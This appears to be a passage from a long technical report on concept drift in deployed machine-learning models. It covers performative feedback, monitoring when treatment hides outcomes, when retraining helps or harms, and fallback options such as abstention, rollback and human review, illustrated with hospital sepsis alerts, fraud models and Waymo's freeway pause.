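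Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point of defaults. A model that predicts 10% leads to 15% defaulting. The next model predicts 15%, which leads to 17.5%, and later predictions approach 20%. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$, which holds here because $\varepsilon$ is one half. If each point of predicted risk added a full point of defaults, the predictions would rise until everyone defaulted.

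A stable model can still be a bad one. When the lender predicts a 20% default rate, its predictions match the outcomes and a monitor would detect no problem, but twice as many people default as at the normal rate. The average squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicted 0% for everyone, only 10% would default and the error would fall to 0.10, even though the prediction would be ten points too low. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from the best available.

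The condition is also hard to check, because an overseer rarely knows $\varepsilon$. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out seasonal changes and outside shocks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) finds stable points under weaker assumptions about the loss, but stability there has the same limited meaning.

### The hospital that treats the patients it flags

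Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom are at high risk of a complication. Without extra treatment, 40% of the high-risk patients and 2% of the other 900 would develop it. The treatment cuts the high-risk group's rate to 5%. A model flags anyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%. After release, staff will treat everyone it flags, but the hospital first runs the model for a month without showing them the flags.

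| Stage | Patients flagged | Complications in the high-risk group | Complications in all | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, flags hidden from staff | 100 | 40 | 58 | 7.8% |
| In use, staff treat flagged patients | 100 | 5 | 23 | 11.3% |
| After retraining on the treated patients | 0 | 40 | 58 | 5.8% |

Once staff act on the flags, 95 of every 100 flagged patients have no complication, so the flags look wrong because the treatment worked. The measured error rate rises from 7.8% to 11.3%, which could set off an alarm that triggers retraining. The new model would estimate these patients' risk at 5% and stop flagging them, so staff would stop treating them and 35 more patients a month would have complications. Yet the measured error rate would fall to its lowest level, because it gives a missed complication and an unnecessary flag equal weight.

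If each model trains only on the latest month and doesn't use treatment as an input, the next model will relearn the 40% risk and the flags will return. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between two models forever. A small change in predicted risk can have a large effect here, because crossing the 20% line changes a patient's treatment.

One remedy is to predict what would happen without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that such a model can stay stable under retraining. In the example, it would keep predicting 40% however well the treatment worked. But the hospital must then estimate an outcome it no longer observes in most high-risk patients.

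### Monitoring when treatment hides the outcome

Two studies by overlapping teams examine how to monitor such a model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses only untreated patients and checks whether those with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as before. This is safer than tracking the overall error rate, which can change simply because doctors start to trust the model more.

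The method requires either that doctors' treatment choices among patients with the same predicted risk are unrelated to how those patients would fare untreated, or that any bias from those choices stays constant. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, the first assumption fails, but the second may still hold. If doctors also come to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgement, the second fails too. In the worst simulated case of this kind, the monitor's chance of detecting a real change fell by 30%.

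The researchers set the monitor to raise a false alarm in 10% of runs. With a fixed model, it came close to that rate once it had enough initial data. With models that kept retraining on untreated patients, and no change in the patients, the alarm rates were as follows:

| Retrained model | Change measured in probabilities | Change measured in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 10% | 16% |
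| Boosted decision trees | 19% | 24% |

Some of these extra alarms reflected real but slight inaccuracies in the retrained trees' probabilities. They would still mislead an overseer who took them as evidence that the patients had changed.

Heavy reliance on a model can also delay true alarms. In one simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When risk changed most among those patients, detection took much longer because few of them went untreated. At the imagined hospital, where staff treat every flagged patient, this monitor would have no high-risk patients to check.

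Feng and colleagues also tested the monitor on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its readings suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers list new drug practices, a different mix of patients and the effects of COVID-19 infection as possible causes. The monitor could not distinguish between these, and the researchers had set its false alarm rate at 20%, so the right response to the alarm would have been to investigate.

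### What randomised treatment costs

Randomly choosing some flagged patients to receive usual care removes the bias. Suppose the imagined hospital gives usual care to 10 randomly chosen patients out of the 100 it flags each month, and 4 of them have complications. Each of the 10 represents 10 flagged patients, so the hospital estimates that 40 of the 100 would have had complications without treatment. This method, inverse probability weighting, counts each patient in inverse proportion to their chance of receiving the care they got.

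But with ten patients, the estimate's standard error is about 15 percentage points. After a year and 120 patients, it is about 4.5 points, but by then the policy would have caused about 42 extra complications. Withholding such an effective treatment for the sake of monitoring would be hard to justify. Randomisation is easier to defend if the treatment's benefit is uncertain or the treatment is in short supply. Where it is ethical, Feng and colleagues suggest another option, which is to randomly withhold the model's recommendation and leave doctors free to treat.

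Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, tested how much randomising care would improve monitoring. In their simulation, a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors can book a follow-up appointment for those at risk. The researchers compared seven monitors. Three used randomised care, three used doctors' ordinary decisions, and a simpler one ignored the effect of treatment.

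Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes under follow-up, which was the rarer choice. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without follow-up, because it left fewer such patients to observe. A hospital could therefore accept the ethical drawbacks of randomisation and still detect a change later than it would have otherwise.

The simple monitor was fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the share of correct flags had already dropped when doctors began to use the model, but in other cases it was among the slowest. The best monitors checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, and they worked about as well without randomisation. Feng and colleagues consider the version without randomisation reasonable for this case, although it assumes that the records contain everything that affects both doctors'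 choices and patients' outcomes. It can also raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

### Recognising feedback before an update

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment for overseers who don't know whether a model influences its own data. They divide cases into groups by the value of one input and assign each group a prediction, regardless of what the model predicts. They then swap the predictions at regular intervals and test whether a group's cases become more or less common depending on the prediction assigned to it.

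The test worked well on water-quality and loan data to which the researchers had added feedback. It failed on card-fraud data in which only 0.17% of purchases were fraudulent. When there was no feedback, the test still reported it in up to 20% of cases, although the significance level was 1%. DDM missed the feedback in every experiment, because feedback doesn't always raise the error and sometimes lowers it. The test can miss feedback once the model and its data have settled into a stable state. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which might be acceptable in a music service but would not be in a hospital.

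The hospital can check more safely by comparing each retrained model with the current one before release. It should list the patients whose predicted risk has fallen most and count how many of them were treated. If the fall is concentrated among treated patients, a clinician should review the update. A swing back towards an earlier model's predictions is another reason for review, although a seasonal illness could cause the same swing.

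When hospital staff treat the patients a model flags, a fall in the share of correct flags is a poor reason to retrain the model, because effective treatment lowers that share by preventing the predicted complications. A milder illness would also lower it, but should lower the complication rate among comparable untreated patients too. If there are too few untreated patients to tell, the hospital has no evidence that the high-risk group has become safer, and it should not release a model that stops flagging that group.

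## When retraining repairs a model and when it makes it worse

Retraining teaches a model the new conditions but usually makes it forget some of the old ones. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, describe this as moving the two ends of the training window. Moving the end later adds new examples, and moving the start later drops old ones, some of which may still be correct. Strategies for adapting to drift differ mainly in how quickly they add new examples and drop old ones.

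### How each strategy learns and forgets

Constant updating adjusts the model with every new labelled example or batch, whether or not anything has changed. Khan and Sadaoui consider it useful for gradual and incremental drift, though slow to compute. The model loses an old rule only as new examples outweigh it, which is a drawback after a sudden change. In *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021) show a constantly updated classifier that adapted quickly to a mild real drift but kept part of its old rule, which could still cause mistakes.

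A detector-triggered reset discards the model after an alarm and trains a new one from scratch. It suits sudden, severe real drift, when most of what the model learned has become wrong. After virtual drift, a reset would discard much that is still right. *Learning under Concept Drift: A Review* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) therefore suggests adjusting the current model if the drift is mild and replacing it if the drift is severe.

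A sliding window trains the model on only the latest examples. Suppose a bank estimates the fraud risk of one kind of purchase by averaging its latest labels. It gets 100 labels a day, and the risk is about 10% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. With a 90-day window, the estimate lags by about 4.5 points. With a 7-day window, it lags by only about 0.35 points, but the standard error is 1.1 points. About 12 days is the best compromise, with a lag of 0.6 points and a standard error of 0.9. If the risk were steady, the longest window would be best. Oliveira and colleagues likewise note that large windows suit virtual drift and small ones suit real drift, so a fixed window can't suit both.

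A weighted ensemble keeps several models and combines their predictions. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes the Accuracy Weighted Ensemble, which trains each model on one block of data and weights it by its performance on the latest block. Like systems that store a model for each state, this ensemble suits recurring drift, because an old model can regain influence when the conditions it was trained on return. The ensemble loses what it learned about a state when it drops the models trained on that state. An adaptive random forest gives each decision tree its own drift detector and replaces only the trees that perform poorly, which suits drift that affects only some kinds of case.

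Label delay limits most of these strategies. If labels take 30 days to arrive, even a model that updates every night learns from purchases made a month ago.

### A rise in error is not a gain from retraining

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) showed that a fixed model's loss and the best available model can change independently. Drift detectors that monitor the error rate therefore can't detect whether a better model is available.

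Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any model of a given kind can reach. If the current model $f$ was the best of its kind before the drift, the rise in its risk splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{now}}(f)-R_{\text{before}}(f)=\underbrace{R_{\text{now}}(f)-R^*_{\text{now}}}_{\text{possible gain from retraining}}+\underbrace{R^*_{\text{now}}-R^*_{\text{before}}}_{\text{change in unavoidable error}}$$

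If the labels only become noisier, as in the earlier example of a model whose error doubled, the entire increase in error is unavoidable and retraining cannot reduce it.

Retraining could make such a model worse. Suppose the current model follows the best possible rule, and the share of randomly wrong labels rises from 5% to 15%. If a retrained model decides each kind of case by a majority vote of five new labels, it gets about 2.7% of the kinds wrong. Its measured error on those kinds is 85% instead of 15%, so its overall measured error is about 16.9%, compared with 15% for the current model.

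A model's error can also stay the same when retraining would reduce it. This example adds amounts of money to a proof by Hinder and colleagues. Suppose a model can only flag purchases above some amount, and four kinds of purchase are equally common: genuine ones of €10, genuine ones of €20, frauds of €20 and frauds of €30. A model that flags everything above €15 is wrong about a quarter of purchases, and no other limit does better. The thieves who charged €20 then start charging €25. The model still wrongly flags the genuine €20 purchases, so its error stays at 25%, but a limit of €22 would now make no mistakes. The lowest achievable error has fallen by 25 points and the possible gain from retraining has risen by 25 points, so the model's total error hasn't changed and no alarm goes off.

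Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in error reliably signals a gain from retraining if the best achievable error stays constant and the learning method finds the best model given enough data. An overseer rarely knows whether the best achievable error has stayed constant, but can sometimes look for evidence by having two investigators label the same sample independently. If each mislabels 5% of cases at random, they will disagree on 9.5% of the sample. If each mislabels 15%, they will disagree on 25.5%. A jump in disagreement therefore suggests that labelling has become noisier. This check wouldn't show whether the outcomes themselves have become less predictable.

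### Which models can keep their old data

If $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed, old examples are still correct, but some models can't use them alongside the new ones. Hinder and colleagues show that virtual drift never requires discarding old data for nearest-neighbour models, radial basis function networks (which combine many local bumps) or decision trees. It may require discarding old data for linear support vector machines and linear regression.

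Suppose coats sell in January in the northern hemisphere and in July in the southern. A retailer trains a model on its northern stores, then closes them and opens southern ones. The relation between hemisphere, month and sales has not changed, so this is virtual drift. A decision tree can split the data by hemisphere and learn a different rule for each half. A linear model gives each month the same effect everywhere, so the northern examples make its predictions for southern stores worse. The retailer would have to discard those examples or switch to another type of model. The result for trees assumes that the tree can grow as complex as the data require, so a tree limited to one split would have the same problem as the linear model.

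In experiments on eleven datasets with artificially controlled drift, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models benefited most from old data after virtual drift. Random forests and two other ensembles benefited moderately. Naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine did not benefit.

### Resets under severe and mild drift

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested whether better detection leads to better predictions. They made 500 artificial data streams with each of four standard generators. Every stream had 1,000 examples and one sudden real drift near the middle. They combined three learners (nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a Hoeffding tree) with three detectors, including ADWIN. All the learners updated constantly, so an alarm only added a reset. For comparison, they also ran the learners with no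 detector and with an "oracle" that reset them at exactly the right moment.

Detection clearly helped on the Sine streams, where the drift flips most of the correct answers. On the SEA streams, where the drift is mild, even a perfectly timed reset gained almost nothing over constant updating.

A reset helps only once the new model has learned enough to outperform the old one. Suppose a new model's error is 10 points above the best achievable after 100 examples, and this excess halves each time the data double. If drift has added 40 points to the old model's error, the new model overtakes it after 25 examples. If drift has added only 3 points, the new model needs about 330 examples, which is most of those left in one of these streams. The old model also improves during this time if it keeps updating.

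More false alarms correlated with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of data, learner and detector, and with lower error in only two. Later detection correlated with higher error in 23. These relationships may not be causal, because harder streams could produce both more false alarms and more mistakes. The comparison between the oracle and constant updating avoids this problem.

Komorniczak found the opposite, with higher accuracy where there were more false alarms. The results may differ because a model that learns only after an alarm still gets new data from a false one. In Vaquet and Hinder's tests, the model had already learned from the new data, so a false alarm only made it forget.

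All the drift in this study was synthetic and sudden, which should favour detectors. The researchers chose it because it had produced the largest rises in loss in an earlier study from their group, *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2026). In that study, they trained five kinds of model on 400 examples and tested them on 200, with and without drift. They used five synthetic sources and five based on real data, such as electricity prices and card payments. Drift made a fall in performance more likely everywhere, but the increase was much smaller on the real data. Vaquet and Hinder summarise this as a loss that "only marginally increases", but the published results show how often performance fell, not by how much.

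The same study also tested training on a mixture of old and new conditions by adding 200 examples from a different period to the 400 from the period being tested. On the three real datasets without artificially flipped labels, the added examples improved performance more often than they harmed it. Extra data can therefore help more than keeping the training set perfectly up to date. However, a random forest had generated the labels for these datasets, so the true changes in outcomes may have been harder to learn.

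Drift can still clearly harm a model's performance on real data. *OEBench* (2023) compared two real data streams with shuffled copies of the same streams. The models' loss spiked on the original streams but fell steadily on the shuffled ones.

When resets improve accuracy on a real stream, the improvement doesn't prove that the detector found drift. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' comparison on 11 real or partly real streams, naive Bayes was right 76.3% of the time on electricity data and 82.4% of the time when DDM could reset it, but repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time. Labels in this stream come in runs, so a model that restarts often and learns from recent examples has an advantage. In the same comparison, ordinary batch methods such as random forests often beat learners designed for drift, and the type of model often mattered more than whether it adapted to drift.

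### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation avoids label delay by adjusting a model to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. One common method changes some of the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. If an image model gives a blurred photograph of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat, the method may push that figure towards 100%, and the changed parameters then affect predictions on later images. The method also can't learn a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because it never receives the outcomes. If a fraud model already scores a new kind of theft as legitimate, the method would only make those wrong predictions more confident.

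Test-time adaptation can work well over short periods. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three versions on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. On average, adaptation raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. In the hardest condition, one version raised it from 27% to 67%. But each version did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild corruptions, such as a little fog or extra brightness, where the unadapted model was already about 90% accurate or better. The losses were small, about one percentage point in one such case.

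Accuracy did not collapse over 256 batches without a reset, but that is a short run. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, studied streams of around 100,000 batches in which one corruption slowly gave way to another. On the hardest streams, an image model without adaptation classified 14.8% of images correctly. Two adaptation methods, ETA and CMF, reduced this to 1.2% and 1.8%, as errors built up until the models assigned almost every image to a few classes. On the easiest streams, CMF raised accuracy from 54.9% to 61.5%, so good results under mild drift don't show that a method is safe under severe drift.

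Returning the model to its original weights at fixed intervals raised ETA's accuracy on the hardest streams to 23.3%. Lim and colleagues' method resets when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and restores only the layers nearest the output if the problem is mild. It reached 24.5%, so most of the benefit came from resetting itself. An overseer can watch the same signal, but without labels they can't tell whether the model is collapsing or the inputs actually contain fewer classes.

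Another safeguard is to use a fixed copy of the original model to guide the one that adapts. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) suggests that this limits the build-up of errors because the fixed copy can't pick up the adapted model's mistakes. Results still generally depend on how good the original model is.

### How much new data is enough

A drift alarm doesn't show whether there is enough new data to retrain. DDM trains the replacement model on the cases that arrived between the warning and the alarm, and in the earlier example there were only about fifty. But if the overseer waits too long for more, the outdated model stays in use.

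Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER for data such as sensor readings, where similar states tend to lead to similar next states. After an alarm, CALIPER predicts each new reading from the one before it, using other readings taken since the alarm. Each of these gets a weight

$$w_i=e^{-\theta r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is its distance from the current state and $\theta$ controls how strongly the test favours close matches. CALIPER repeats the prediction for several values of $\theta$ and recommends retraining once the data meet two conditions:

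1. There are enough close matches. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, must reach a set multiple of the number of inputs plus one, even at the largest $\theta$. This size equals the number of readings if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single reading dominates.
2. The total prediction error never rises as $\theta$ increases. This suggests that nearby states are a useful guide to what happens next, so the data contain a pattern that a model could learn.

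The researchers compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, using motion-capture, chemical-plant, car-sensor and chaotic data. The best fixed size varied widely. For one neural network, 512 examples gave the best results on the chemical plant but the worst on motion capture. CALIPER was usually close to the best fixed size without tuning for each dataset.

CALIPER also usually beat constant updating, but the size of the advantage depended on the model. On motion capture, the simple neural network had a mean squared error of 7.1 with CALIPER and 412.6 with constant updating, which suggests that the updates had become unstable. On the car data, a transformer did slightly better with constant updating, at 1.87 compared with 1.95 to 2.07 with CALIPER.

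CALIPER doesn't check whether the data are accurate. A sensor that reads 2 cm too high still produces a regular pattern, so its readings could pass. The test also wouldn't suit the bank's card purchases, because one customer's purchase is little help in predicting the next customer's.

For rare outcomes, an overseer should count the rare cases rather than all the examples. A bank that sees one fraud a day needs more than three months to collect 100 new ones. Keeping old frauds in the training set would shorten the wait, as long as fraudsters still use some of the old methods.

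### What should justify retraining

Before retraining, an overseer needs trustworthy inputs and labels, enough data from after the drift, and a reason to expect a gain. Of the bank's four alarms, only the one about student cards can meet all three conditions. The other three do not, because the model was already working well in December, the currency fault corrupted the inputs, and the thieves' undisputed purchases had false labels.

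We might expect retraining to improve a model if the old training data barely covered some group, or if the relation between inputs and outcomes is known to have changed. A rise in error is a weaker reason to expect improvement, because the task may have become harder.

Before releasing the new model, the overseer should check that it does better than the old one on the same recent cases, which neither has trained on. Suppose the bank holds back 2,000 labelled purchases and the models give different answers on 100 of them. If the models were equally good, the new one would be right on about 50 of the 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Being right on 65 would be strong evidence of an improvement, and the estimated gain would be 30 correct answers in 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points. In the example where only label noise had increased, the new model would have shown no such advantage.

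These cases need independently checked labels, since a model trained on false labels will score well on a test that contains the same errors. The bank should also compare the share of frauds caught, the results for groups such as students, and performance on older cases whose conditions may return. If the new model passes, the bank can test it on a small share of live traffic in a canary release.

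A better model can become available without any rise in error, as when the thieves moved from €20 to €25. So the bank should train and test a new model at regular intervals, even without an alarm, and replace the current model only if the new one does better.

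## Fallback, rollback and human review

Retraining needs trustworthy data from the new conditions, which may take weeks to arrive. Some faults also aren't caused by old training data. Until the problem is fixed, the overseer can limit what the model decides, restore an earlier version, switch to a simpler method or have people check the results. Drift can also undermine each of these safeguards.

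### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A model that abstains answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Let $s$ be the model's calibrated confidence, $C$ the cost of a wrong decision, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the share of cases that reviewers get wrong. Referring a case is the cheaper option when

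$$(1-s)\,C>c+h\,C$$

Suppose a wrong decision on a purchase costs the bank €50, a review costs €4 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. The bank should then send a purchase to a reviewer whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being wrong about it.

Referring low-confidence cases to human reviewers works only if the model's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. Say a fraud model scores 1,000 purchases a day, refers 100 of them to reviewers and gets 10 of the other 900 wrong. Thieves then find a new method, and the model wrongly approves another 50 of those 900 with 95% confidence. The error rate on the purchases it decides rises from 1.1% to 6.7%, but it still refers 100 a day, so the reviewers don't notice the change.

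Drift can also leave a model with low confidence on far more cases, which it then refers to human reviewers. If referrals jump from 100 to 400 a day, the individual decisions may be safe, but the reviewers can't keep up. A jump in referrals is therefore a useful warning, though a steady number is only weak evidence that any drift is benign.

A model's confidence is a particularly weak guide when data are missing. SmartBrief's *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability* cites a Microsoft Research study in which leading clinical models still gave confident answers when the researchers withheld key inputs. An overseer can guard against this with fixed rules that ignore confidence, such as referring every patient whose record lacks a blood test the model relies on for human review.

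### Restoring an earlier version

Rolling back to a saved model is quick and needs no new labels, but the overseer must prepare for it in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends treating each update as a controlled change, with version control, preset validation criteria, documented approval and the ability to suspend the system or roll it back. The saved version should include the data-processing code and decision thresholds as well as the model, because an old model may make errors on inputs processed by newer code.

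The overseer should restore the last version trained before the fault began, which may be well before the alarm. If a feed broke on the 10th and the alarm came on the 13th, a bank that retrains every night has three suspect models and needs the one from the 9th. As with the currency fault, the bank must also stop the nightly retraining. Rollback doesn't undo decisions, so someone still has to unblock the cards that the faulty model blocked.

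The old model also has to fit current conditions. Suppose a fresh model errs on 5% of cases, a fault in the latest update has raised this to 8%, and each week of age adds 0.1 percentage points to a model's error rate. Rolling back to last month's version is clearly worthwhile, but a version more than 30 weeks old would make more errors than the faulty one.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates how much a model's performance can decline with age. It tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, the model missed one more case among every 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among every 89 without it than it had in the original period. Few overseers would choose to restore a model that old, but a hospital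 that seldom updates its model may have no newer version.

### Simple rules and safe stops

Whether to switch a model off depends on what replaces it, and an overseer should work this out before an emergency. For example, if a bank switches off its fraud model and declines every card purchase instead, it stops all card fraud, but its customers can't use their cards to buy food.

Shutting down an AI system can itself be dangerous. A document from the California State Assembly describes a Pony.ai car whose driving system switched itself off after a software error, and the car quickly hit barriers in the road. To stop safely, a moving car has to carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling onto the shoulder, so the part of the system that does this has to keep working when the rest has failed.

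Stopping part of a service is often enough. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, did this when its cars were at risk of driving onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the company restricted where and when its cars could operate, to avoid conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied this limit to every affected car on 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent fix. This approach works only if the system can detect which conditions it is in.

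People outside the company can also trigger a partial stop. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules under which emergency officials can order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This lets a fire crew act on a danger that the company's monitoring hasn't detected.

If the fallback is a person doing the job unaided, that person needs to have stayed in practice. Doctors who have relied on a model for years may have become worse at spotting what it detects. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists this loss of skill among the harms researchers still need to work out how to measure.

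### The sepsis alert in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier. Nurses prompted the pause by reporting that there were too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

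Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' impression by counting alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

The model need not have been at fault for all of that rise. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%. But a fall in patient numbers can't explain the 410 extra alerts a day.

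Finlayson and colleagues point to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since COVID-19 also causes fever. Such a change would be real drift. The alert counts are consistent with this explanation, but also with the model correctly flagging a sicker group of patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

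The pause was defensible either way. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. But the pause also left staff without automatic warnings about patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis.

It is hard to say how much that loss mattered. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. If 14% of patients would otherwise die, this would mean about 2.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. But hospitals that install alerts may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, and the studies cover only emergency departments.

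Before they had such models, hospitals used simple rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. Going back to these rules would probably not have helped much in April 2020, because many COVID-19 patients would have met the same criteria. A hospital in this position can hide the alerts from staff but keep computing the scores. It can compare the scores with later diagnoses to find out whether the alerts are worth restoring.

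### Waymo's freeway pause

According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the first incident happened on 5 November 2026, when three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other markets, as Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports.

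Passengers lost freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Some trips south of San Francisco take 45 minutes to over an hour without the freeway. Rides on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million a week.

A few incidents triggered this response, and a monitor that tracked average safety might have missed them. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Such figures are weak evidence of safety in a rare situation where one mistake could kill a road worker.

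Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, and this expansion had brought its cars into more of these closures, which is virtual drift. It isn't clear that the roads themselves had changed.

The same problem had already caused a pause in the spring. A Waymo committee reviewed six cases of cars entering freeway construction zones and then seven more in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, and the company restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars entered the zones because they either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in the summer.

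Rollback would therefore not have helped in November, because the previous software had the same weakness. The update hadn't fully fixed it. Waymo was still working on a further fix when it filed a recall for the closed-lane problem on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

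Regulators are also investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Overseers should test a released fix before assuming it works.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not published a number. If a car wrongly enters a share $p$ of the closures it meets, the chance of $n$ independent encounters without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in 1,000, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an incursion. It could collect these in tests with a specialist behind the wheel, provided the closures are as varied as those on real roads.

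### How many alarms a reviewer can check

Human review requires people who have enough time and can recognise a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that having a clinician in the loop is not enough if that person can't reliably detect errors, lacks time to question the outputs or receives too many of them.

Sepsis alerts show how quickly false alarms can use up reviewers' time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 62% of the sepsis cases and raised no alert for 87.6% of the other stays. Because those other stays were nearly 30 times as common, about one in seven alerts (14.5%) was correct, which is normal for a rare condition.

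Imagine a hospital where 14.5% of alarms are real and each takes ten minutes to check. Nurses have eight hours a day in total for this work, enough for 48 alarms. The hospital normally gets 45. Its alarms then increase by 43%, as they did in Wong and colleagues' study. If the nurses check alarms in the order they arrive, the results are:

| Situation | Alarms a day | Hours needed | Real alarms | Unchecked alarms | Real alarms unchecked |
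|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 43% more, same share real | 64 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 43% more, all the extra ones false | 64 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 16 | 1.6 |

Even on a normal day, the nurses spend about 69 minutes reviewing alarms for every real case they find. They also never see the 38% of sepsis cases that set off no alarm, so reviewing alarms can't show whether the model has started to miss more cases.

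The nurses could check the highest scores first, which would leave fewer real cases unchecked if the model still ranks patients well, but drift may have made the ranking less accurate. Saving the extra alarms for the next day wouldn't help, since the backlog would grow by 16 a day and a sepsis warning is of little use a day late.

Delays build up even before the work exceeds the available time, because alarms come in bursts. If one reviewer works continuously, alarms arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

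$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,m$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and $m$ is the average number of minutes per alarm. With ten-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps each alarm waiting for ten minutes on average. At 90%, the wait is 90 minutes. A hospital that wants quick responses has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

### Alarm fatigue and deference

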